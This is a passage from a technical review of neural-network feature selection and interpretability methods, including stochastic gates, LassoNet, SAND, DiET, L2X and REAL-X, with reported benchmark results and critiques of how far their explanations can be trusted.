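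The value of $\sigma$ matters mostly at the start of training. At $\mu = 0.5$, the penalty's slope is largest when $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope would be about 30,000 times smaller, and the gates of irrelevant inputs would hardly move.

The noise also lets the network correct early mistakes. Without it, a gate that reaches zero has no slope and stays closed. A noisy gate at $\mu = -0.5$ still opens 16% of the time, so training can raise $\mu$ again if the input is useful. In one experiment with 60 examples, Yamada and colleagues saw the gate of a relevant input reopen after 4,000 passes through the data, but it never reopened in a version without noise.

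On real data, a few inputs can be enough. Yamada and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and tuned $\lambda$ to keep about six of the 784 pixels. Average accuracy was 92.4%, and the selected pixels were similar across 20 random starts. When they drew the gates from a distribution with heavier tails, accuracy was almost the same (91.7%), but the pixels varied much more between runs. Many different sets of six pixels evidently do about equally well, so a stable selection is partly due to the method and doesn't prove that those six pixels are the only important ones.

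Another test used 221 variables to predict survival from breast cancer, including 200 randomly chosen genes added as distractions. The gated network kept two variables and ordered patients by survival time slightly better than the same kind of network with all 221, scoring 0.633 against 0.612, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Concrete selectors and LassoNet

Stochastic gates have one gate per input. The concrete selector layer of Abid and colleagues instead has one node per input to be *kept*, so the user sets the number $k$ directly. At first, each node outputs a mixture of all the inputs. The share of input $j$ in the mixture is

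$$m_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log\alpha_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log\alpha_i + g_i)/T\big)},$$

where the network learns the scores $\alpha_j$, $g_j$ is random noise, and the temperature $T$ falls from 10 to 0.01 during training. Suppose the values of $\log\alpha_j + g_j$ for three inputs are 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 10$, the shares are 37%, 33% and 30%, so the node tries out all three. At $T = 1$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at $T = 0.1$ the first input has more than 99.99%. By the end, each node passes on a single input. If the temperature starts too low, the nodes settle on poor inputs before they have explored the others.

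In this design, two nodes can choose the same input. Nilsson, Wijk and colleagues (2024), in *Indirectly Parameterized Concrete Autoencoders*, found that this happens often and that training becomes unstable when it does. They instead computed each node's scores by passing a learned vector through a linear layer that all the nodes share. With this change, the nodes chose different inputs and accuracy was much better.

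LassoNet takes a third approach, which extends the lasso to neural networks. In *LassoNet* (2019), Lemhadri and colleagues added a direct linear connection from each input to the output, alongside the usual hidden layers. Write $\theta_j$ for the weight of input $j$ on the direct connection and $W_{jk}$ for its weight into hidden unit $k$. Training penalises the sizes of the $\theta_j$, as the lasso does, and also enforces

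$$|W_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \quad \text{for every } k.$$

With $M = 10$ and $\theta_j = 0.03$, no first-layer weight of input $j$ can exceed 0.3 in absolute value. If the penalty drives $\theta_j$ to zero, all of these weights must also be zero, so the input has no effect on the network's output. With $M = 0$, only the linear part remains, which for a classifier is penalised logistic regression. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023) notes this about its own version of the method.

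The bound lets the hidden layers use an input only if LassoNet also keeps a linear weight on it. This is awkward for an input that matters only in combination with others, such as one of the two coins that together decide a label. A linear weight on such a coin doesn't help prediction, so the hidden layers have to cancel its effect.

Nilsson and colleagues measured how accurately networks classified new examples with each selector:

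| Method | Handwritten digits | Spoken letters | Mouse proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gates | 92.3% | 85.0% | 68.2% |
| LassoNet | 90.1% | 84.3% | 77.1% |
| Concrete selector | 83.1% | 75.8% | 63.1% |
| Concrete selector with shared layer | 94.1% | 91.9% | 94.3% |

These differences depend heavily on the set-up. In *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022), the ordinary concrete selector reached 95.6% on the mouse proteins, so the 63.1% above probably reflects the network's training as much as the inputs it chose.

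### Sequential Attention

When two inputs are near copies, a selector that picks all its inputs at once may keep both, although the second adds almost nothing. Sequential Attention avoids this by choosing one input at a time. Inputs that it has already chosen enter the network unchanged. It multiplies each remaining input by an attention weight,

$$\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ not yet chosen}} e^{w_j}},$$

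and trains these weights together with the network. After a while it adds the input with the largest weight to the chosen set, resets the weights, and continues. If input 2 copies input 1 and the first round chooses input 1, then in the second round input 2 has nothing to offer, and an input with new information can win. To save time, Yasuda and colleagues train a single network throughout and divide the training period into $k$ parts, one for each choice.

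For linear regression, a slightly modified version of the method is provably equivalent to orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that always adds the input most correlated with the remaining error. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, but choosing inputs one at a time seemed to help in experiments. With 64 pixels chosen this way, a network classified 96.3% of handwritten digits correctly. When the method chose all 64 at once, accuracy fell to 93.2% and the pixels clumped together. On spoken letters, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 78.2%. On the mouse proteins, choosing all the inputs at once made no difference, perhaps because those inputs overlap less.

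Yasuda and colleagues contrast their single mask with earlier attention methods that computed a mask for each example and then combined the masks. The single mask adds only one trainable number per input. They tested it on a dataset of more than three billion online advertisements, each with 39 inputs. It did better than the other methods when 15 to 25 inputs were kept, but a lasso method did better with 10, and the best methods performed similarly with 30 or more.

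### ScoresActivation

Covaci, Galiș and colleagues (2025), in *ScoresActivation*, want a ranking of all the inputs instead of a subset. Their first layer learns a score $s_i$ for each input, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each input by its weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = w_i x_i.$$

At the end of training, the weights are the ranking, with no further computation.

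They compared this ranking with mean absolute SHAP over 100 test examples. On a dataset of their own, both methods correctly ordered the five inputs that decided the label. On three standard synthetic problems, neither method got the whole order right, but ScoresActivation put the correct input first in all three and SHAP in none. The new layer also raised accuracy. On data with 5 relevant and 11 irrelevant inputs, a transformer trained for 1,000 passes through the data classified 75.5% of test examples correctly without the layer and 97.8% with it. On breast cancer data, accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.5%.

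The perfect ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the relevant inputs in that dataset had values between 4 and 10 and the irrelevant ones between 0 and 1, so the two groups differed in scale as well as in relevance. An input's score is a weight that only multiplies the input, and the next layer can undo the multiplication. A weight of 0.05 followed by a connection of strength 20 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 followed by a connection of strength 2, but the input with the smaller weight would rank far lower. Covaci and colleagues argue that the weights of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero, but their argument assumes a penalty that favours using few inputs, while the training they describe minimises only the prediction error.

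### SAND

Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, make the same point about multipliers in general: without noise, the first layer's weights would simply absorb them. Their method therefore replaces whatever it removes from an input with noise:

$$\tilde{x}_i = a_i x_i + (1 - a_i)\,\eta_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i^2 = k,$$

where $\eta_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A larger weight in the next layer amplifies the noise along with the signal, so it can't undo a small $a_i$.

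The second equation fixes the total, so one input can become clearer only if others become noisier. For example, with two inputs, $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.5$, the multipliers start at $a_1 = a_2 = 0.71$, and each input carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the first input is more useful and training raises $a_1$ to 0.95, $a_2$ must fall to 0.31. The noise on the first input then drops to about 0.08, and the noise on the second rises to 1.03. This makes the second input less useful still, so training tends to lower $a_2$ further. The process ends near $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. SAND then sets all but the $k$ largest multipliers to exactly zero.

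Unlike stochastic gates, SAND needs no penalty and no search for $\lambda$, because the user states the number of inputs. The network is also ready to use at once, whereas the four rival methods in the comparison trained a new network on the selected inputs. These are some of the results, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | Inputs kept | SAND | Best rival | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60 of 784 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
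| Spoken letters | 60 of 617 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Madelon (synthetic) | 5 of 500 | 73.2% | 86.2% | 57.5% |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 3 of 8 | 0.521 | 0.589 | 0.440 |

SAND was about as accurate as the best competing method on most datasets, much worse on Madelon, and better on house prices. When Pad and colleagues hid six informative inputs among 100 inputs of pure noise, SAND never selected more than one wrong input in a run. The user still has to choose $k$, and the method returns exactly $k$ inputs even if fewer matter.

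### One gate for a whole region

A gate can also control a group of inputs. If $r(p)$ is the region that contains pixel $p$, the network receives

$$\tilde{x}_p = z_{r(p)}\, x_p,$$

and the penalty becomes $\lambda\sum_r \Phi(\mu_r/\sigma)$, with one term per region. The regions can be square patches, areas of a brain atlas or bands of wavelengths. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 needs 196 gates instead of 50,176. If regions differ in size, the user can multiply each term by the number of pixels in the region, so that a large region has to earn its place.

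Sharing one gate across a patch of pixels can keep evidence that separate gates would remove. Suppose each of 100 pixels in a patch slightly improves the prediction, with a slope of 0.003, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty's slope at the start is 0.048, which is larger than each pixel's slope, so separate gates would all close. A shared gate stays open because the pixels' slopes add up to 0.3. Sharing also helps when neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. The best solution under the penalty with separate gates is to keep a few scattered pixels, while a shared gate keeps or removes the whole patch. The drawback, as for SHAP with superpixels, is that an open region lets in everything inside it.

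SAND's developers built a hand-held camera that lights a scene with one coloured LED after another, in 15 narrow bands from ultraviolet to infrared, and a network that labels each pixel as lentil, wood, stone or background. They wanted to select only some of the bands because using fewer makes the camera cheaper, faster and cooler. The training data held 50,000 spectra for each of the four classes, and each spectrum recorded a single pixel's brightness in the 15 bands. The network uses the same 15 multipliers for every pixel, so each multiplier switches one band on or off for the entire picture.

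SAND selected the bands during training by learning the multipliers together with the network's weights. It kept nine of the 15 bands and didn't retrain the network afterwards. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for all 15 bands. The rival methods scored between 91.6% and 91.8%, and these differences are too small to rank the methods. With nine bands, the camera could skip six of its 15 exposures and classify scenes in real time on its own processor.

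Fischer, Birk and colleagues (2022), in *FeaSel-Net*, designed a similar method with spectra from medical samples in mind. It also selects inputs during training. Once the network performs well, the method removes the least important inputs, lets the network adapt and repeats. They demonstrated it on a standard table of wine measurements rather than on spectra.

In *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, Alishiri and Arzani (2026) attribute predictions to regions of the input but do not select regions. They divide maps of blood flow and air flow into four equal areas and calculate how much each contributes to a prediction. Their model is a sum of integrals over the map, so each area's contribution can be separated exactly. They divide the maps after training, for one example at a time, and training keeps every term of the model, so no area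 is ever shut off.

Researchers selected regions of brain scans in this way before deep learning became common. In *Classification with Sparse Overlapping Groups* (2014), the regions were overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 voxels in functional scans, and a linear classifier selected them as it learned its task. One method tested for comparison, the group lasso, had to choose the same voxels for every person. It did badly at finding the areas that neuroscientists expected to matter, because their locations varied slightly between people. In *Sparse Overlapping Sets Lasso for Multitask Learning* (2013), a method with no flexibility about the voxels within a block kept almost all the blocks. Both papers propose letting people share blocks while the voxels selected within them differ.

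### What a closed gate guarantees

Stochastic gates select one set of inputs for the whole dataset because the gates don't depend on the example. Once $z_j = 0$, the network receives zero in place of $x_j$ whatever the value of $x_j$ is, so its output can't depend on that input for any example, including examples unlike any in the data. A mean absolute SHAP value of zero doesn't guarantee this. Stochastic gates also don't require choosing a background, and noise doesn't accumulate over thousands of irrelevant pixels.

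In the four-point example, SHAP attributed the outputs entirely to $x_2$. A network trained on the same outputs with a suitable penalty on each input would keep $x_1$, which predicts the outputs perfectly, and close the gate on $x_2$.

The guarantee concerns only what the network uses, so an input with a closed gate may still be related to the label. If two inputs are exact copies, the network needs only one, and which one it keeps can be random. A biologist who assumes the selected genes are all the genes involved in a disease would therefore miss those that duplicate the information in the selected ones. Conversely, a suppressor variable's gate stays open if the penalty for open gates is low enough, because the variable improves the network's predictions.

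Open gates are less informative than closed ones because they all tend to end at 1, so they don't rank the inputs. A user can, however, raise $\lambda$ in steps and see which gates close first. The guarantee covers only the network that learned with the gates. A hospital that already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it to get the guarantee, because a guarantee for a second network wouldn't apply to the first.

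### When objects move between images

Using a shared mask assumes that each input means the same thing in every example. Abid and colleagues say they treat the pixels of handwritten digits as separate features because the digits are centred. The clothing pictures and the photographs of household objects in these benchmarks are also centred, so good results on them are weak evidence that a shared mask would work on ordinary photographs.

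Take the watermark of 20 by 20 pixels again, in images of 224 by 224, and suppose the network needs to see all of it. The number of gates that must stay open depends on where the watermark can appear:

| Position of the watermark | Open gates needed |
|---|---|
| Always in the same corner | 400 |
| In a random corner | 1,600 |
| Anywhere in the image | 50,176 (all of them) |

In the last case the mask is correct, since the network does need every pixel for some image, but it tells the reader nothing.

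A stricter limit makes the result harder to interpret. If only 400 gates can stay open and they form a square block, the block overlaps the watermark in at most 3.6% of images. Spreading the gates evenly over the image works better, because about three of them fall on the watermark in a typical picture, which may be enough to detect it. But the mask would then be a grid of isolated dots, which looks like clutter and doesn't reveal the watermark. Using patches doesn't solve this, because the watermark can appear in any of them.

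Aligning the images first avoids the problem, but this is only possible for some data, such as brain scans. Otherwise, the gates have to control something that keeps its meaning when objects move, such as a wavelength. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead lets the mask move with the object. It trains a second network together with the classifier to draw a new mask for each image, so it no longer gives one set of important inputs for the whole dataset.

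## Can training make the explanation of each prediction cleaner?

Because a shared mask can't follow moving objects, researchers have also tried changing the network so that each image gets its own cleaner map. Some change the training objective and then draw the map with an ordinary saliency method. Others add a second network that chooses which pixels to keep in each image.

### What a cleaner map can mean

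A map can become cleaner because the network has stopped using the background, or only because its gradients have changed while its predictions have not. Suppose a network computes raw scores for "cat" and "dog", and a softmax turns them into probabilities that depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel to both scores leaves every prediction the same, but raises the gradient of each score at that pixel by 100. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to all the scores can change their gradients arbitrarily.

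A blank area can mislead too. Suppose a pixel $x$ is always 0 or 1 and the network computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50(x - 0.5)}}.$$

The output jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 when the pixel changes, but the slope at both values is below one billionth, so a gradient map would leave this decisive pixel blank. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) raises a related concern about training that penalises gradients on irrelevant regions, because gradients explain highly non-linear models poorly. Replacing pixels and checking how the output changes is therefore better evidence of what a network uses than how its gradients look.

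### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, build such a replacement into training. For each batch of images, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input.
2. Replace the $k$ inputs with the lowest gradients by random values from their normal range, which gives a masked version $\tilde{x}$.
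3. Run the network on both versions.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the masked version replaces the original. If the network gives a dog picture 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", and the masked version 70% and 30%, the divergence is

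$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.12.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, which worked in all their experiments, this costs the network about as much as the classification error of 0.11.

The penalty depends on how replacing pixels actually changes the output, so it can change what the network uses. It doesn't directly flatten steep gradients, because a ripple like the one in $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ hardly changes the output and so adds almost nothing to the penalty. The network's own gradients also determine which inputs are masked, so the network may learn to do without an input that happened to have a low gradient early in training.

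When Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in handwritten digits with black, accuracy fell faster after guided training than after ordinary training. For movie reviews, removing the words with the highest gradients lowered the model's score for its prediction by an average of 0.240 after guided training, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Results were mixed on ten synthetic time-series datasets in which the informative inputs were known. For a convolutional network, guided training increased the margin by which gradient maps beat a random ranking in precision from 0.106 to 0.168. For a transformer, gradient maps remained less precise than a random ranking, and the margin by which integrated gradients beat it fell from 0.061 to 0.044.

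Training takes longer because every batch needs the extra steps. On CIFAR-10, it took about 155 minutes instead of 47 and used twice the memory. Users also have to choose $k$, and the right value depends on how much of a typical image is irrelevant.

### Why adversarial training gives sparse maps

Adversarial training wasn't designed to improve explanations, but it removed the irrelevant block from the BlockMNIST maps. A linear score $w \cdot x$ shows why it might. An attacker who can change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by

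$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, as the lasso does, and favours a few large weights over many small ones. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer. They analyse an objective that matches adversarial training for certain measures of error. As the data and the hidden layer grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at suitable rates, the solutions approach a classifier that has the smallest combination of average gradient size and complexity among all classifiers with the lowest possible error. In this setting, the cleaner map belongs to a different function from the one learned without adversarial training.

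Adversarial training with practical attack sizes lowers accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Gini index of the gradient maps, which is 0 for an even map and close to 1 for a concentrated one, rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. The maps also became less stable relative to the outputs, changing more when the class scores barely changed. Blurring the activation maps in an early layer restored some of this stability but lowered accuracy on ImageNette by another four points.

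### Distractor Erasure Tuning

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that saliency maps are unfaithful when networks are not robust to erasing irrelevant parts of the input. For example, painting the sky grey in a photograph of a camel may change the prediction merely because a grey sky is unfamiliar. A method that finds important regions by erasing them would then wrongly mark the sky as important.

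Their remedy, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), starts from an already trained network and a mask for each training image that keeps every pixel. It writes the masked image as

$$x_s = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot q,$$

where $m$ is the mask and $q$ is a plain colour close to the dataset's average. It then alternates between the masks and the network:

1. With the network fixed, shrink each mask while keeping the output for $x_s$ close to the output for $x$.
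2. Round the mask values to 0 or 1, keeping fewer pixels in each round.
3. With the masks fixed, adjust the network so that its outputs for $x_s$ and $x$ agree, while its output for $x$ stays close to that of the original network.

The theory behind DiET divides each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest part that contains all the information about the label and leaves the rest, the distractor, unrelated to the label. By this definition a suppressor variable belongs to the signal, since predictions are worse without it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient mask recovers the signal if the classifier is ideal and robust to erasing the distractor, and if the signal contains no redundancy. Photographs rarely meet the last condition, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other.

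They tested DiET on two datasets where the pixels that matter are known. In one, a digit appears at a random place among smaller digits and patches of noise. In the other, they added a barely visible patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray. When they moved the patches to the X-rays with pneumonia, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it was using the patch. The table gives the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and the pixels that matter. FullGrad is a gradient method that also counts the network's bias terms.

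| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |

DiET changes both the network and how the map is made, so these scores don't show how much robustness contributes. DiET's maps generally beat gradient maps even on the original network, which suggests that the search for a small mask accounts for part of the gain.

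The tuned networks gave the same answer as the originals for at least 99.5% of images. That is reassuring, but networks that agree this often can still use different pixels, so DiET's map explains the tuned network and may not explain the original.

Another experiment shows that gradients can be a poor guide to what a network uses. Bhalla and colleagues trained networks to have gradients that highlighted the top-left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM then gave useless maps, while DiET's maps changed little.

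### One network selects, another predicts

In instance-wise selection, the model computes a mask as part of each prediction. A selector network takes the whole input and selects which features to keep. A predictor network receives only those features, usually with zeros in place of the rest, and predicts the label. The selector computes a new set of gates for each example, unlike gates shared by all examples, which are fixed after training.

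L2X, introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018), keeps at most $k$ features per example, and the user sets the same $k$ for all examples. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, instead applies a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature it keeps, so the number can vary between examples. It decides whether to keep each feature with a separate weighted coin flip, and a third network that sees all the features makes training more stable. L2X can also explain an existing network by training its predictor to reproduce that network's outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this amounts to training a substitute model.

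Once trained, the selector produces a mask in a single pass. The mask also appears to guarantee that the pixels the selector dropped did not influence the prediction, because the predictor never receives them.

### How a corner pixel can reveal the class

The guarantee fails because the selector has seen the whole image, and its choice of pixels can carry a message. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the top-left pixel is white in every picture. This pixel says nothing about the class. But the selector can recognise the animal itself, keep the corner pixel for cats and keep nothing for dogs:

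| Picture | Corner pixel | What the selector keeps | What the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | white (1) | the corner pixel | 1, then all zeros | cat |
| Dog | white (1) | nothing | all zeros | dog |

The predictor is right every time. If a selection that showed the real evidence needed 20 pixels of the animal's ears, its penalty would be $20\lambda$ per picture. The code's penalty is only $\lambda/2$ on average, so training favors the code even though the resulting map is useless as an explanation.

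Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this is a general problem. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such an objective selects at most one feature per example. In their experiments, L2X classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly while passing on only one pixel per image.

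Leakage can also hide a feature that matters in every example. Suppose the sign of one feature determines which of two rules applies. The selector can drop that feature whenever it is positive, because the predictor learns to treat a zero as "positive". *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested this on three synthetic tasks. The deciding feature should have been selected in every example, but INVASE selected it in only about 51% of them and L2X in about 58%.

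Leakage can also occur without a trained selector. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution method explaining only the predicted class can leak that class, because it may omit evidence for the others. The remaining pixels then make the prediction look more certain than it is.

### Training the predictor separately

Jethani and colleagues expose the code by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs from which they drop each feature with a probability of one half. The evaluator never learns from the selector's choices. In the example, it receives the corner pixel equally often with cats and with dogs, so its predictions from that pixel alone are no better than chance. The remove-and-retrain test would not detect the code, because the retrained network could learn it.

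Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way as the evaluator. The selector then has to find features that help a predictor with which it has agreed no code. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits, where a network that saw every pixel reached 97.8%:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
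| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, L2X's 11.4% is close to guessing. The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because its predictor learned from the same kind of random masks as the evaluator. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. These rankings show that REAL-X's selections were useful to doctors, but the EVAL-X results are better evidence about leakage.

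REAL-X's predictor has to work with any random subset of features, which is difficult when there are many. Hide&Seek keeps joint training but changes what replaces the dropped features. Like SAND, it mixes each feature with noise, but the selector sets the proportions separately for each example. The noise comes from the same feature's values in other examples. In the cat-and-dog dataset, a dropped corner pixel would get its value from another picture, where it is also white, so its value wouldn't indicate whether the selector had kept it.

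Hide&Seek and REAL-X both selected the deciding feature in 100% of examples in the median run. Training and explanation took about 5 seconds with Hide&Seek, compared with 76 seconds with REAL-X and 79 minutes with INVASE. When every pair of features had a correlation of up to 0.9, Hide&Seek found the deciding feature more than 99.4% of the time.

Photographs may be harder because Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently, so dropped regions would look like static and kept ones would stand out. The selector could then signal the class through the location of the kept regions. Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible if each feature is either kept or dropped and the replacements fit the kept features, but such replacements are hard to generate.

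### Spatial Information Bottleneck

Other recent work goes back to shaping the gradients. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, computes the gradient of

$$\tfrac12 \sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. This quantity is 0.25 when two classes are equally likely and 0.41 when one has 90%, so its gradient shows which pixels affect how concentrated the prediction is. The method treats areas with large gradients as foreground. It penalises variation in the gradient over the rest of the image, and it encourages images with similar foregrounds to have similar gradients there. The training images need only class labels, not outlines of the objects.

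Shu tested the method on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and three image collections (one each of birds, pets and dogs), with four network designs. Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points. Training needed about 2.4 times as much time and twice as much memory.

The evidence that the maps improved is weaker. On ResNet-50, the overlap with the boxes around the objects rose by about one percentage point for Grad-CAM maps and by 0.02 for plain gradients. The insertion score (higher is better) improved in all 12 combinations of network design and image collection (birds, pets and dogs), but the deletion score (lower is better) got worse in nine of them. This may be because the new networks stay more confident whenever part of an image is missing, which would raise both scores even if the ranking of pixels were no better. A comparison with randomly ranked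 pixels would help settle this.

The penalty acts on gradients, so low saliency in the background of these maps doesn't prove that the network no longer uses the background. The higher accuracy shows that the network itself changed, but not that it now relies more on the object.

### Spatial Attention Noise Masking

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* makes the stronger claim that its masks show which regions caused a prediction. One network draws a mask for each image and fills the hidden parts with random noise that has the same average and spread as the image. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked and the whole image. Training rewards correct answers on both, similar internal representations of the two, and smooth masks with most values near 0 or 1. These are the accuracies:

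| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New network, whole image | New network, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

On 500 ImageNet photographs, the masks ranked pixels slightly better than Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the prediction. The masks scored 57.5% on insertion and 16.0% on deletion, compared with 57.2% and 18.7% for Occlusion. On the ultrasound scans, the masks often kept the whole central area because they could meet the target for hidden pixels largely by hiding the black border.

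The masks show evidence that is sufficient for a prediction, not all the evidence that the network uses on a whole image. The evidence may not even be sufficient, because the network that makes the mask receives the whole image and trains together with the classifier, so the shape of the clear area could signal the class. Training the same classifier on whole images may discourage this, but the experiments don't include a test like EVAL-X. The insertion score can't rule it out either, because the classifier has learned from images with noise in the same places.

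A test with swapped backgrounds gives more direct evidence of what the network uses. When the researchers placed ImageNet objects on unrelated scenes, the ordinary network classified 57.2% of the images correctly. The new network classified 60.0% correctly with masks and 57.3% without them. Hiding part of the scene evidently helped a little, but learning to draw masks didn't make the classifier noticeably less dependent on the background when it saw the whole picture. A user who reads the mask as an explanation of the whole-image prediction would probably underestimate how much the background matters.

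### Whether cleaner maps are easier to combine

Cleaner maps remove one obstacle to averaging. Noise on thousands of irrelevant pixels can outweigh the relevant ones, but a mask that is zero on the irrelevant pixels adds nothing to the average there. Masks of zeros and ones also share a scale, so their average at a position is the fraction of images in which the selector kept that position.

For tabular data, averaging the masks can give a useful ranking of features. Ellinson and colleagues averaged Hide&Seek's masks over 100 breast tumours, each described by the activity of 100 genes. Two genes with established links to breast cancer came first, with averages of 0.999 and 0.951. SHAP also ranked them first. Neither was in L2X's top ten, where the scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.64.

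Objects appear in different positions from one photograph to the next. If a watermark can appear anywhere, even perfect masks of it would average to almost zero at every position, so users would still have to combine the masks by named part, as Segment Attribution Tables do.

Leakage would make the average misleading. In the cat-and-dog example, the corner pixel would score 50% and the ears 0%. Minimal masks can be misleading even without leakage. If either eye is enough to recognise a cat, a selector might keep the left eye in half of the pictures and the right eye in the other half. Each eye would then score 50%, although "eyes" as a single part would score 100%.

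## Does selection during training find the right inputs more reliably?

Some training-time selectors find the right inputs more often than averaged attributions do, but others do no better. Both kinds of method fail when the network hasn't learned its task. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data, where researchers choose which inputs determine the label and can count how many of them each method ranks highest.

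### A few relevant features among thousands

The most direct comparison is in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024). Each of its synthetic datasets had 1,000 examples. In four of them, two to six features determined the label, and added random features, called decoys, brought the total to as many as 2,048. The values of every feature were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the relevant features didn't stand out by their scale.

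Two of these datasets had only two relevant features. In XOR, the label is positive if exactly one of the two is above 0.5, so neither is useful without the other. In RING, the label is positive if the two features, plotted as a point in a square, lie near a circle around the centre. Each feature is somewhat informative by itself, because a value very close to 0 or 1 rules out a positive label. The other two datasets combined these rules, and one of them added a rule about the sum of two more features.

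For the attribution methods, Passemiers and colleagues trained a small network, computed attributions for examples held out of training, and averaged the absolute values. They then checked how many of the relevant features each method ranked on top. If two features were relevant, for example, only the top two places counted. These are the averages over all numbers of decoys, with the score that a random ranking would get added for comparison:

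| Method | XOR | RING | RING and XOR | RING, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LassoNet | 81.8% | 34.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| CancelOut (one learned gate per input) | 60.6% | 34.1% | 37.5% | 55.8% |
| Plain gradients, averaged | 57.6% | 31.8% | 34.6% | 53.9% |
| Sampled Shapley values, averaged | 55.3% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 52.8% |
| Concrete selector | 22.7% | 19.7% | 19.2% | 25.8% |
| Random forest | 54.5% | 100% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
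| Random ranking | 18.2% | 18.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

LassoNet was clearly better than averaged attributions on XOR. It found both relevant features with up to 512 features in total but, judging by its average, found neither with 1,024 or 2,048. On RING it was only slightly better than plain gradients. CancelOut's lead over gradients was small everywhere, and the concrete selector did little better than a random ranking. Training for only 30 passes through the data at a low learning rate may partly explain the concrete selector's failure, since its results in other studies also depended heavily on the set-up.

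The choice of attribution method hardly mattered. On XOR, all ten that the researchers tested scored between 55.3% and 57.6%.

Random forests did so well on RING because a decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and either RING feature is useful for the first split. On XOR, splitting on one relevant feature doesn't help until the tree also splits on the other, so neither is more likely than an irrelevant feature to be chosen first.

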